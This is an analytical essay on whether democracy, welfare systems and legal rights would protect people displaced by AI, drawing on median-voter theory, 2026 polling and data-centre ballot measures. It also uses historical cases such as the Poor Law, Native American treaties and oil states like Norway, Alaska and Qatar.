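Few handloom weavers could vote for the Parliament they petitioned. People displaced by AI in today's democracies would already have the vote, and under full displacement they would be the majority. A majority can in principle vote itself an income whether or not anyone needs its work.

### The tax the median voter would choose

Economists often make this argument with the model in Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In the model, everyone pays the same rate of income tax, and the government divides the money equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay, so they want some tax, and the poorer they are, the higher the rate they want. The median voter, the one with the middle income, decides the outcome because a majority would reject any rate above or below the one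 that voter prefers. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so the median voter usually gains from redistribution. The rate that voter wants is limited because people work less when they keep less of their pay.

A common simplification replaces people's decisions about work with a fixed cost of taxation. At a tax rate of t, the economy loses a fraction t²/2 of its income, which is small at low rates and grows quickly. Raising the rate by one point then costs the median voter 1 percent of their own income and brings them (1 − t) percent of mean income. They want the rate to rise until the two are equal, which gives:

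**preferred tax rate = 1 − (median income ÷ mean income)**

Suppose mean income is 100 and median income is 70, which is roughly the ratio for American households. The median voter prefers a tax rate of 30 percent, keeps 49 of her own income, and receives 25.5 in transfers, for a total of 74.5. Under full displacement, a median voter who owns nothing has no income before transfers, so the ratio of median to mean income is zero and she prefers a tax rate of 100 percent. At that rate, half of all income is lost, and everyone, including the owners of AI, receives 50. This would be more than enough to match the income people would have had without AI, which takes 28 percent of output after ten years of 10 percent growth.

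The rate reaches 100 percent only because, in the simplified model, revenue keeps rising up to that point. In Meltzer and Richard's own version, a voter who doesn't work picks the rate that raises the most money, which is always below 100 percent. It could be far below if owners can move their capital abroad or stop investing. If taxation cost the economy t² instead of t²/2, the displaced voter would choose 50 percent and receive 25, which is no longer enough.

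The original model also leaves out capital. Meltzer and Richard point out that a pensioner with a lot of property would vote to tax wages but oppose taxes on property. Without wages to tax, the outcome would depend on how much capital the median voter owned. Someone whose dividends came to 70 percent of mean income would again want a tax rate of only 30 percent.

Displaced people might not need to be a majority to win redistribution. If 40 percent of voters had lost their jobs and had no income, the voter with the median income would still have a job, but about five sixths of other workers would earn more. That voter would gain from redistribution too. The model assumes that this low-paid worker would side with people who don't work, but in practice many low-paid workers resent paying for benefits they can't claim. An equal payment to everyone might avoid some of that resentment.

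### Whether unequal democracies redistribute more

At a ratio of 0.7, the model predicts that the government will redistribute about a quarter of all income, which is within the range that rich countries spend on social programmes. The model does badly on a harder test, its prediction that more unequal places redistribute more. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested the model on American states between 1979 and 1991. They found little convincing support for it in earlier work, and their own results contrasted with those Meltzer and Richard had reported. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, also note that the data often contradict the prediction.

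Researchers have also studied what happens when people gain the vote. A review on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, describes the findings as contradictory. Historical studies tend to suggest that redistribution rose when countries became democratic, but a comparison across countries found no link between democracy and government spending. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that democracy can change how much a government redistributes without reliably reducing inequality. They suggest inequality may persist because rich people capture the government, politicians cater to the middle class instead of the poor, or democracy opens up new opportunities that only some people can use.

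In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared answers to 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed in the United States from 1981 to 2002 with the changes the government adopted. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference to what was adopted. Critics reanalysed the same questions and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of them. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time, which is only a small advantage.

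That agreement may not last. Middle-class and rich Americans are largely in the same labour market today, and both dislike recessions and high taxes on earnings. If one group lived on transfers and the other on AI profits, they would disagree about the size of the transfers every year. So the 10 percent of questions on which they now disagree are the better guide to what would happen under full displacement, and on those questions the middle class loses slightly more often than it wins.

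### Workers who expect AI to help them

In the median-voter model, people vote according to their current income, but real voters may go by the income they expect. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, used surveys and experiments in Western Europe to study workers whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. These workers were less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that they tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

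Exposure is different from displacement, so we can't tell from the result how the same people would vote after losing their jobs. But it suggests that the workers with the most at stake may not demand protection while they still have bargaining power. For example, an accountant who expects AI to raise accountants' pay has no reason to vote for a tax on AI.

Americans are more pessimistic about work in general than about their own work. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 72 percent agreed that AI would mean fewer job opportunities, but only 19 percent felt a great deal of anxiety about its effect on employment and job security. A third felt a great deal of anxiety about privacy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. People who expected AI to speed up growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points,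 but people who didn't expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points.

### What Americans said they would support

Verasight also asked about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69 percent among people told only that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64 percent among those told it was Sanders. In the group not given his name, support ranged from 81 percent among people under 30 to 62 percent among those over 65. This age gap would fit Meltzer and Richard's point about pensioners with property, since older Americans own more shares, but older Americans also tend to be more conservative.

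These numbers overstate how hard people would push for the bill. The survey offered no "don't know" option and no argument against the transfer, and only 21 percent strongly supported it when the question didn't name Sanders. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, used a tougher method in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It had people read short arguments for and against 79 economic policies, and 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents afterwards.

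The most popular policies would do little under full displacement. Labour-market and training measures were significantly more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership, but retraining is useful only if there is other work to do. Voters may first use their influence to get help suited to earlier kinds of automation, and ask for income or ownership later, when they have less leverage.

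### The votes on data centres

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 local measures about data centres on ballots on 3 November 2026, 21 of them in Ohio. All but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory, and the places that voted were not a random sample, since such questions mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry.

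Voters who rejected data centers were mainly defending their communities. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution. Blocking a data center is also easier than compensating displaced workers, because a town can refuse permission by itself, while compensation requires a national tax and payments that continue for decades.

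Even so, the results show that local voters can have leverage even if nobody needs their work. AI companies need land and electricity, and voters can withhold permission to use them. A town could demand payment in return for permission. This leverage is weaker if a company can build in the next county or another country, and it disappears if a higher level of government takes the decision away from local people.

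Candidate elections gave voters a less precise way to act on their views about data centres. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) describes how winning Democrats in Texas campaigned on data centres, including a Senate candidate who wanted to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost $3.3 billion. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

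This helps explain why the median-voter model fails so often. Meltzer and Richard's result applies to elections about a single issue, and the local measures were close to single-issue votes. In a general election, a displaced worker who wants higher transfers may care more about immigration, abortion or crime, and a party can win that worker's vote without offering any transfers. The United States has no national referendums, so Americans could not force a federal vote on compensation alone.

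### Hall's unemployment threshold

The political economist Andrew Hall argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but that a real backlash, with concrete demands for punitive policies, had not begun. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026), he predicts that it will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Hall calls the number arbitrary but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, so two points would have reversed the 2024 result. Those estimates come mostly from times when output and employment fell together, and they may not apply when output grows while employment falls.

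Hall also expects the reaction to spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs. Voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like them, so a plumber whose daughter can't find a first office job might vote differently even while plumbing pays well. That wider reaction would help displaced workers while they were still a minority.

By November 2026, data centres were swaying elections although unemployment was only 4 percent. Hostility to AI can therefore win elections well before large job losses. This is still consistent with Hall's view that opposition to data centres may have more to do with people not wanting them nearby than with AI.

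If unemployment rose two points from 4 percent, roughly 3.4 million more Americans would be looking for work. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who leave the workforce, so it might not cross Hall's threshold for years if displacement mainly took the form of early retirement and young people never finding a first job.

### Why elites shared the vote

How safe the vote is depends partly on why people got it. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that elites in Western countries extended the vote because they feared revolution. Their theory explains why elites would give away power rather than money.

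Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and a revolution would leave the poor with 30 a year from then on. The poor can organise a revolution in only about one year in ten. In those years the elite will pay to prevent it, but in the other nine they have no reason to pay. Even if the elite handed over all 100 each time, the poor would average only 10 a year, so revolution would still be the better choice. If the poor get the vote and use it to secure 35 a year, they do better than they would by revolting, and the elite keep 65. The vote makes redistribution credible because the poor can use it even in years when they can't organise a revolution.

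Hall draws a similar lesson from the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, which came amid sit-down strikes and the threat of more radical change. He thinks displaced people have to bargain for a settlement themselves, and that AI companies can't design one for them in advance. He is therefore sceptical of the companies' proposals for shorter working weeks and public wealth funds.

Fear of revolution is one of several explanations for why elites extended the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite gained from a wider franchise, because politicians with more voters to please spent less on favours for a few and more on public goods such as clean water. Women in most countries won the vote without threatening revolution, often through long campaigns, competition between parties, or changes brought by war. British history supports a mixture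 of explanations. The Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots, but it mainly gave the vote to middle-class men and left nearly all weavers without it.

### Whether the vote would outlast the threat

If governments extended the vote mainly because they feared unrest, full displacement would remove much of what has kept the vote secure. Strikes would no longer stop production, and governments with AI-run police and armies might need fewer people to put down a revolt. Taking the vote away would also become easier, because a coup has always needed willing soldiers and officials, and AI could replace many of them.

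The incentive to take the vote away could grow at the same time. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that democracies are least stable where inequality is high, because voters there demand heavy taxes and the rich have more to gain from a coup. Combined with the median-voter model, this implies that a displaced majority would want the highest taxes just when owners would save the most by abolishing elections or making them matter less. The high taxes a majority could vote for are therefore a poor measure of what displaced people would receive.

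Elections can also continue after many people have lost the ability to vote. Black men in the American South gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870, and federal troops helped enforce it. After the troops stopped enforcing it in 1877, white politicians used violence, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Southern landowners still depended heavily on Black labour, so being needed for work did not protect the vote either.

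The grounds for optimism are better in rich countries now. Owners of AI companies compete with each other and disagree about politics, and some would probably support the displaced. Nearly every adult citizen can vote, so no small group could lose that right without an obvious change in the law. If elites extended the vote for reasons other than fear, as Lizzeri and Persico suggest, they would also have less reason to withdraw it once the fear was gone. But these protections are strongest against openly abolishing the vote, and do much less to stop elected governments from ignoring what voters want.

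### People who already vote without working

Pensioners are the most encouraging comparison. They have no jobs and so cannot strike, yet governments in rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group. In the United States, about three quarters of citizens over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. In Britain, governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, and have mostly done so, although they dropped the link to earnings for 2022–23. Meltzer and Richard treat a growing number of pensioners as similar to extending the vote to poorer people, because both add voters who gain from taxes on wages.

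Pensioners succeed partly because of advantages that displaced workers might lack. Many pensioners paid into the system for decades and regard the pension as something they earned. Younger voters have parents who draw a pension, and they hope to draw one themselves. A 30-year-old who has never had a job would have no record of contributions, and an AI company's owners would not expect to need the same payments one day.

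The vote has protected poor parents without jobs much less than it has protected pensioners. In 1996 Congress ended the American entitlement to cash welfare for poor families and replaced it with a programme that has time limits and work requirements. Those parents were a small group that many voters disapproved of, and poor people vote less often than rich people. The contrast with pensioners suggests that a group's size, its turnout and whether others accept its claim matter more than whether its members work. A displaced majority would be large, but it would have high turnout and an accepted claim only if people kept voting after losing their jobs and came to see their payments as something everyone was owed.

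### Signs that votes are losing force

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a feedback loop. If AI concentrates income, wealthy people gain influence over policy, and a weaker democracy then does less to limit inequality. This can happen while elections continue, so counting elections would miss it. The comparisons in the table are more useful.

| Sign | What to compare | What else could explain it |
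|---|---|---|
| Popular policies rarely become law | How often majority-backed policies pass when the rich oppose them | Polls that didn't mention the costs |
| Elections stop affecting transfers | Transfers as a share of lost wages, before and after a change of government | A coalition or divided legislature |
| Higher authorities overrule local votes | How many voter-approved restrictions survive new state or federal laws | A real national shortage, for example of electricity |
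| Parties rely on fewer donors | The share of campaign money from AI companies and their owners | A boom that makes those donors richer without changing policy |
| Displaced people stop voting | Turnout among people without jobs and workers of the same age | An election with little at stake |
| Voting gets harder without a job | Whether new rules require documents or fees that displaced people often lack | Rules that affect everyone equally |

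Each comparison needs a baseline from before large job losses, because American legislatures have always failed to pass many popular policies. One baseline is the local votes of November 2026, when voters in the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Anyone can check in a few years whether those bans are still in force.

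## Whether welfare systems and legal rights would hold

The handloom weavers had no welfare state and would have had to fight for one. People in rich countries already have one, and their benefits continue unless somebody acts to stop them. But governments designed these benefits for societies where most adults work, and some of the legal rights behind them are weaker than recipients tend to assume.

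### A century of rising social spending

Our World in Data traces public spending on pensions, health care, families, unemployment and similar needs back to 1880, using three combined datasets. Barnett and colleagues put this spending at less than 10 percent of output in the early 20th century. EUbusiness' *EU spending on social benefits 2024* gives 27.3 percent for the European Union, ranging from 12.4 percent in Ireland to 32.5 percent in Finland.

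Barnett and colleagues expect welfare support to keep growing, because countries that grow richer support more of the people for whom work is hardest and least useful. Their main example is child labour. Children as young as five used to help on farms because their families could not afford to let them be idle. Once machines raised output per hour of work, families could manage without children's earnings, and governments set up schools and outlawed most child labour. Societies might one day see all human labour as unnecessary or even inhumane. They also doubt that the rich could block redistribution, because the rich would already have abolished progressive income taxes if they could.

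However, the children who stopped working had parents who earned enough to support them, and employers wanted educated workers later. Adults who lost their jobs to AI would depend on people who are not their parents and don't expect to need their work. The survival of progressive taxes shows that the rich don't always get their way, but this evidence comes only from societies where everyone else can strike as well as vote.

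The trend is also limited to a few programmes. Dynan and colleagues found that spending on American benefit programmes other than Social Security and the main health programmes has only kept pace with output. Applying the overall trend to displaced workers means assuming that voters will treat them as generously as pensioners and patients.

Bruenig (2026) argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* that well-established social-democratic policies could handle AI's effects on the distribution of income. Most people already don't have a job, which counts in favour of this view. In the United States, about 160 million of the 340 million people do paid work, and the rest are mostly children, pensioners, students, disabled people and carers.

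But many of those people live on a relative's wages, and this support does not appear in any government budget. Counting family support and taxes, each worker supports roughly one other person. If half the jobs disappeared, each remaining worker would have to support more than three others. Under full displacement, the state would have to replace the support families now provide, in addition to what it already pays.

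### Benefits that assume people work

Wages fund many benefits and determine who qualifies for them. An American normally needs about ten years of work to earn a Social Security pension. A 50-year-old who loses a job to AI has probably qualified already, but a 20-year-old who never finds one would not qualify on their own record. Governments have also recently come to rely more on wages. Many raised social security contribution rates in 2024 to pay for ageing populations and health care, according to the OECD's *Governments increased tax revenues in 2024 to meet rising spending needs* (2025).

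People of working age who receive benefits are usually expected to look for a job. Most American states pay unemployment insurance for no more than 26 weeks. Germany's basic benefit lasts longer, but the law describes it as support for job-seekers, and officials can reduce it if a recipient refuses reasonable work. Such rules would make little sense if there were no jobs to find. A government could drop them, but it could also keep them to limit spending.

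Public attitudes may change more slowly than the labour market. Bruenig cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, while 17 percent favoured direct income support.

### What happens when a benefit rises only with prices

An indexation rule adjusts a benefit automatically, usually in line with prices or wages. The choice of index matters little when the economy grows slowly, but it becomes very important when growth is fast.

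The average American retiree receives about $24,000 a year from Social Security, which is 27 percent of output per person (about $90,000). Once a pension starts, it rises only with prices. If output per person grew 10 percent a year after inflation, it would reach $233,000 in ten years and $605,000 in twenty. The pension would still buy what $24,000 buys today, but it would fall to 10 percent of output per person after ten years and 4 percent after twenty. With 2 percent growth, it would still be 18 percent after twenty years.

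Even a benefit that rises with prices can fall short for people whose spending is unusual. Suppose AI halves the price of most goods while housing costs double. For an average household that spends half its money on each, prices rise 25 percent, so a benefit of $1,000 a month becomes $1,250. A pensioner who used to spend $800 on rent and $200 on everything else now needs $1,700 to buy the same things.

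Linking benefits to wages works well while wages grow with the economy, but it would be dangerous if AI displaced many workers. Social Security uses average wages to calculate a new retiree's pension. If average wages fell by half before someone turned 60, the formula would cut that person's pension by about half, however much output had grown. The average includes only people who earn wages, so it might not fall for a while if the remaining jobs were well paid.

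A benefit linked to output per person would avoid both problems. It would also give recipients a share of growth by default, unless their opponents persuaded the legislature to stop it. Recipients of a price-linked benefit must persuade the legislature to act each time they want a share.

### Statutes, constitutional rights and property

Most benefits rest on ordinary laws, which a legislature can change by majority vote. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that people do not own their Social Security benefits, though many Americans think they do because they have paid for them.

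Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 to 1955 and then drew a pension of $55.60 a month, according to the Cato Institute. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It then stopped his pension under a 1954 law, passed long after he left the party. Nestor argued that the government had taken his property.

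The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no "accrued property right" in the benefits. It contrasted Social Security with an annuity, where a customer's payments buy a contractual right to an income. Congress had expressly kept the power to alter or repeal any part of the programme, and the Court thought Congress needed that flexibility as conditions changed. The Constitution would prevent only a "patently arbitrary" cut with no rational justification. In 1971 the Court confirmed that taxing people's wages to fund the programme does not limit Congress's power to set benefits.

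A constitutional right is harder to remove than one created by ordinary law. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held that everyone in need has a right to the means for physical survival and for a minimum of social, cultural and political life. The case concerned the basic benefit for job-seekers, which began in 2005 at €345 a month for a single adult. The court held that the legislature cannot abolish the right and must keep updating the benefit in line with the country's development and current living conditions. That would give displaced people some claim to a share of growth.

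But the right does not guarantee any particular amount. *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code* (2010), the court's summary of its ruling, explains that judges can reject an amount only if it is "evidently insufficient" or the legislature calculated it badly. The court rejected the €345 on the second ground only. Officials had, for example, subtracted spending on furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any, and had left out education. The court also objected to updating the benefit through a pension formula based partly on wages, which had no connection with what people need to live. It gave the legislature until the end of 2010 to recalculate. The new figure, in 2011, was €364, which was €5 more than recipients were already getting.

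Courts can still use the test for evident insufficiency to strike down a benefit that a government has neglected, but this can take many years. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2012) struck down cash payments to asylum seekers because the amount had not changed since 1993, and the payments had been losing value for 19 years by then.

Full displacement would also undermine Germany's method of calculating benefits. Officials base the amount on what the poorest single-person households spend, excluding those on social assistance. If nearly everyone lived on benefits, the households left in the sample would be property owners. Including recipients would make the calculation circular, since they can spend only what the benefit gives them. Judges would have to approve another standard, which might be less generous. The constitution does not mention benefits. Judges later derived the right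 to them from its clause on human dignity, which the drafters wrote with the denial of rights under the Nazis in mind, as Bittner explains in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*.

Ownership usually protects the amount of compensation more strongly. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so if it seized $100,000 of shares, it should have to pay about $100,000. But this protects only people who own something, and it doesn't protect them from taxes or inflation. The samurai kept legal title to their bonds, but rising prices reduced what the income could buy.

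### How England cut its poor relief

England had a welfare system long before it had mass voting. From 1601, the Poor Law required every parish to tax property and support people who could not support themselves. According to the economic historian Boyer, spending peaked at 2.7 percent of output in 1818–20, and many working people considered relief an entitlement.

In 1834 Parliament set out to end relief at home for able-bodied people and make them enter workhouses instead. Historians disagree about how strictly local officials applied the new rules, but relief spending per head fell 43 percent after inflation between 1831 and 1841. Green, Mesevage and colleagues (2025), in *The new poor law and the health of the population*, estimate that cuts of this size raised death rates among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 percent and reduced rural life expectancy by 2 to 4 percent.

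Relief had been generous partly because it suited employers. In grain-growing areas, farmers needed many labourers at harvest but few in winter. They dominated parish government, so they could lay off workers and have other taxpayers help support them until the farms needed them again. The 1834 Act reduced the farmers' power. Middle-class men who had gained the vote in 1832 also wanted lower taxes, according to The Peel Web's *The reduction in poor relief in Northumberland*. Most people who received relief could not vote.

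Protest had mixed results. Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830–31, which helped prompt the inquiry that recommended the cuts. In the industrial north, strong opposition delayed the new system. Officials in Nottingham agreed in 1837 to allow relief outside the workhouse when unemployment was high, according to The Victorian Web.

The next big cut required no new law, so checking only whether the Poor Law was still in force would not have revealed it. In the 1870s local officials, encouraged by central government, became much less willing to help people outside workhouses, and the number receiving such help fell by a third between 1871 and 1876.

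Displaced people today would be better placed than those labourers because they can vote. But the Poor Law was more than 230 years old in 1834, older than any modern welfare state, and the taxpayers in charge still cut it back when they wanted to spend less.

### Treaty rights after the balance of power changed

The treaties between the United States and Native American nations are a harsher test, because they were formal agreements about land. In 1867 the Kiowa and Comanche accepted a reservation on the condition that no part of it could be given up unless three quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal negotiators collected 456 signatures for a sale. The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which put the share who had signed at 81 percent. Later records showed 639 men aged 21 or over, which lowered it to 71 percent. The tribes said that interpreters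 had misled them about the terms. Congress still approved a modified agreement in 1900, and the government opened about two million acres to settlers.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, did not examine the signatures or the alleged fraud, and told the tribes to seek redress from Congress. It also quoted an earlier opinion that treated the tribes' dependence on the government, including for food, as a reason the government needed power over them.

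The Sioux had won a similar treaty in 1868, after fighting the US Army, that reserved the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota for their use. As the US Supreme Court later recounted, the Army kept prospectors out after an expedition found gold there in 1874, but President Grant secretly ended that policy the next year. The Army then defeated the Sioux and took their horses and weapons, which left them dependent on government rations. In August 1876 Congress refused to fund any more rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but in 1877 Congress passed a law taking the land.

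The Sioux could not bring a claim in court until Congress permitted it in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again under a new law, and won in the Supreme Court in 1980. This time the Court refused to presume good faith, and it upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877. The tribes have never accepted the money because they want the land, and Nauman reports in *Black Hills still not for sale* that they still refuse it. The fund had grown to $1.3 billion by 2011, according to PBS's *the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011).

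These nations faced conquest and racial contempt, and most of their members were not US citizens. Citizens displaced by AI in a democracy would start with far more protection. The rations are still the closest parallel to living on transfers, because the government used people's dependence on rations to make them give up something more valuable.

Famous court cases also give a skewed picture, because people don't sue over pensions that are paid on time. Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940, and Congress has mostly used its power over the programme to expand it, although the economy needed workers throughout that time.

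### A checklist for judging a right

The following questions help to judge whether a right would survive a government that no longer needs the people who hold it.

1. How many votes would it take to end the right? An ordinary majority can repeal a statute, while amending a constitution usually takes more.
2. Does its value keep up with the economy automatically, or do the holders have to win each increase?
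3. Does qualifying for it, or paying for it, depend on somebody having a wage?
4. Can officials weaken it without changing the law, as they did in the 1870s?
5. Can the holders go to court themselves, and would a ruling come in time? The Sioux waited 43 years for a hearing and 103 years for a final award.
6. Do people whom the government still needs rely on the same right? Investors would have reason to object if a court let the government seize displaced people's shares, but they might not care about a benefit that only displaced people receive.
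7. What would it cost the government to ignore a court that ruled against it?

Social Security does poorly on the first three. Congress can change it by an ordinary vote, pensions already in payment don't share in growth, and both its funding and people's entitlement to it are based on wages. Its strongest protection is that almost every American family expects to benefit from it, but this might protect it less if the owners of AI companies were paying much of the cost.

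## What states that live on resource income do for their citizens

Some governments get most of their revenue from oil and gas and need little work from their own citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their main income is rent from a resource instead of tax on what people earn. Their record gives some indication of how a government funded by AI would treat people, though all of them have still relied on human labour.

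### Qatar

Migrants made up 94 percent of Qatar's workers and 86 percent of its population in the years before the 2022 World Cup, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Qatari citizens pay no personal income tax and get free health care and education. In 2022 Qatar's emir guaranteed retired citizens at least 15,000 riyals a month (about $4,120) and a housing allowance of 4,000 riyals, according to Qatar News Agency's *Retirement Authority Applauds HH the Amir's Decision Increasing Pensions of Retirees* (2022). A later law kept that minimum for public employees but at first set none for private-sector employees, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers.

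The migrants get far less. Qatar set its minimum wage in 2021 at 1,000 riyals a month plus food and housing, a fifteenth of the minimum pension. Migrants can apply for citizenship after 25 years but rarely receive it, and naturalised citizens cannot vote, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2024* (2024).

Even Qatari citizens from long-established families have little political say. The emir holds most political power, and parties are illegal. In 2021 Qataris elected members of an advisory council for the first time, filling 30 of its 45 seats. Three years later, nearly 91 percent of voters chose to let the emir appoint all the members again, according to the official count cited in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025).

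Qatar is some evidence against the idea that people prosper only while others need their work. The people who keep its economy running have the fewest rights, probably because the state can send any one of them home and recruit a replacement. But Qatar doesn't show what happens to citizens who never work, since most Qataris with jobs work for the state and earn their pensions through those jobs. It also has few citizens to provide for, because they make up only about a tenth of its residents.

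### Norway's fund

Norway puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. The government's spending rule lets it use about 3 percent of the fund a year on average, which is the return it expects after inflation. According to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the 2026 budget proposed using 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8 percent of the fund, to cover 26.8 percent of government spending. Oil & Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund in 2026* (2025) converts the sum to $57.4 billion, which is about $10,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents.

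The money pays for public services, which immigrants use as well as citizens, and nobody receives it as a cheque. All adult citizens can vote in national elections, which governments regularly lose.

The rule limits the percentage of the fund that can be spent, so spending can grow with the fund. According to the IMF, the fund rose from about 400 to 490 percent of mainland output (output excluding oil, gas and shipping) between 2023 and 2024, which raised three percent of the fund from 12 to nearly 15 percent of mainland output. A stock market crash would lower that amount. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports that the growing reliance on the fund has started a debate about adding a limit on spending itself.

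Norway, the usual example of a country that shared its oil wealth well, still gets almost three quarters of its budget from other sources, mainly taxes. Its government therefore has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and at work, and it has never had to decide what to do for citizens whose work and taxes it didn't need.

### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund. For decades, a formula in state law set the amount. After oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money in 2016, which cut the dividend from $2,052 to $1,022 (KTOO's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD cuts*). The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution forbids reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose, so the formula could not bind the budget. Walker said the cut was necessary to protect future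 dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Alaska's politicians now set the dividend every year. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* reports that the governor proposed about $3,600 for 2026, but more than 600,000 people got $1,200, including a $200 energy payment (Sabbatini, 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). The previous year's $1,000 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, although the fund held $83 billion, according to Fortune (2025). That year's dividends totaled less than 1 percent of the fund.

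Alaska has no state income tax, so the alternative to cutting the dividend was to tax people. The 2016 cut cost a family of four about $4,100. That is 10% of a $41,000 income but 1% of a $410,000 income, so richer families had reason to prefer the cut to an income tax. Most voters received the dividend but could not keep it at its old level, though they might have fought harder if it had been their only income.

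To qualify for Alaska's dividend, people must have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* also exclude anyone sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during that year. Refugees and permanent residents can qualify, so the dividend is open to many people whom Qatar's pensions leave out.

### Why Oman shared and Equatorial Guinea did not

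Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares how their people fared. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Equatorial Guinea produced little oil before the mid-1990s, but it had plenty of money for the 15 years up to 2010.

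In 1968 Sultan Said of Oman spent 75 percent of the budget on defence and about 2 percent on health and education combined. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then Marxist rebels in the south wanted to take over the whole country, and a second, more urban group emerged in 1969. In 1970 Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Oman had 3 schools that year and 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976.

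Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to replace them. Separatists don't have this effect, because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state. In a worldwide comparison, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in those that had not. Oil also matters because it lets a ruler pay for soldiers and schools at once, as Sultan Qaboos did in Oman. In the automation model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, payments and force are alternatives, and the government eventually turns from payments to force.

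### The resource curse and its critics

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that governments with large incomes from abroad could expand without taxing their citizens, and so became independent of them. Later writers summed up this idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American revolutionaries' slogan. People who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and a ruler with oil money can buy off critics or pay soldiers to silence them. The wider claim that resource wealth harms a country's politics or economy is known as the resource curse.

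In the first major statistical test, published in 2001, Michael Ross found that countries more reliant on oil tended to be less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace how this result led to hundreds of further studies. But countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, with data going as far back as 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on resources undermined democracy.

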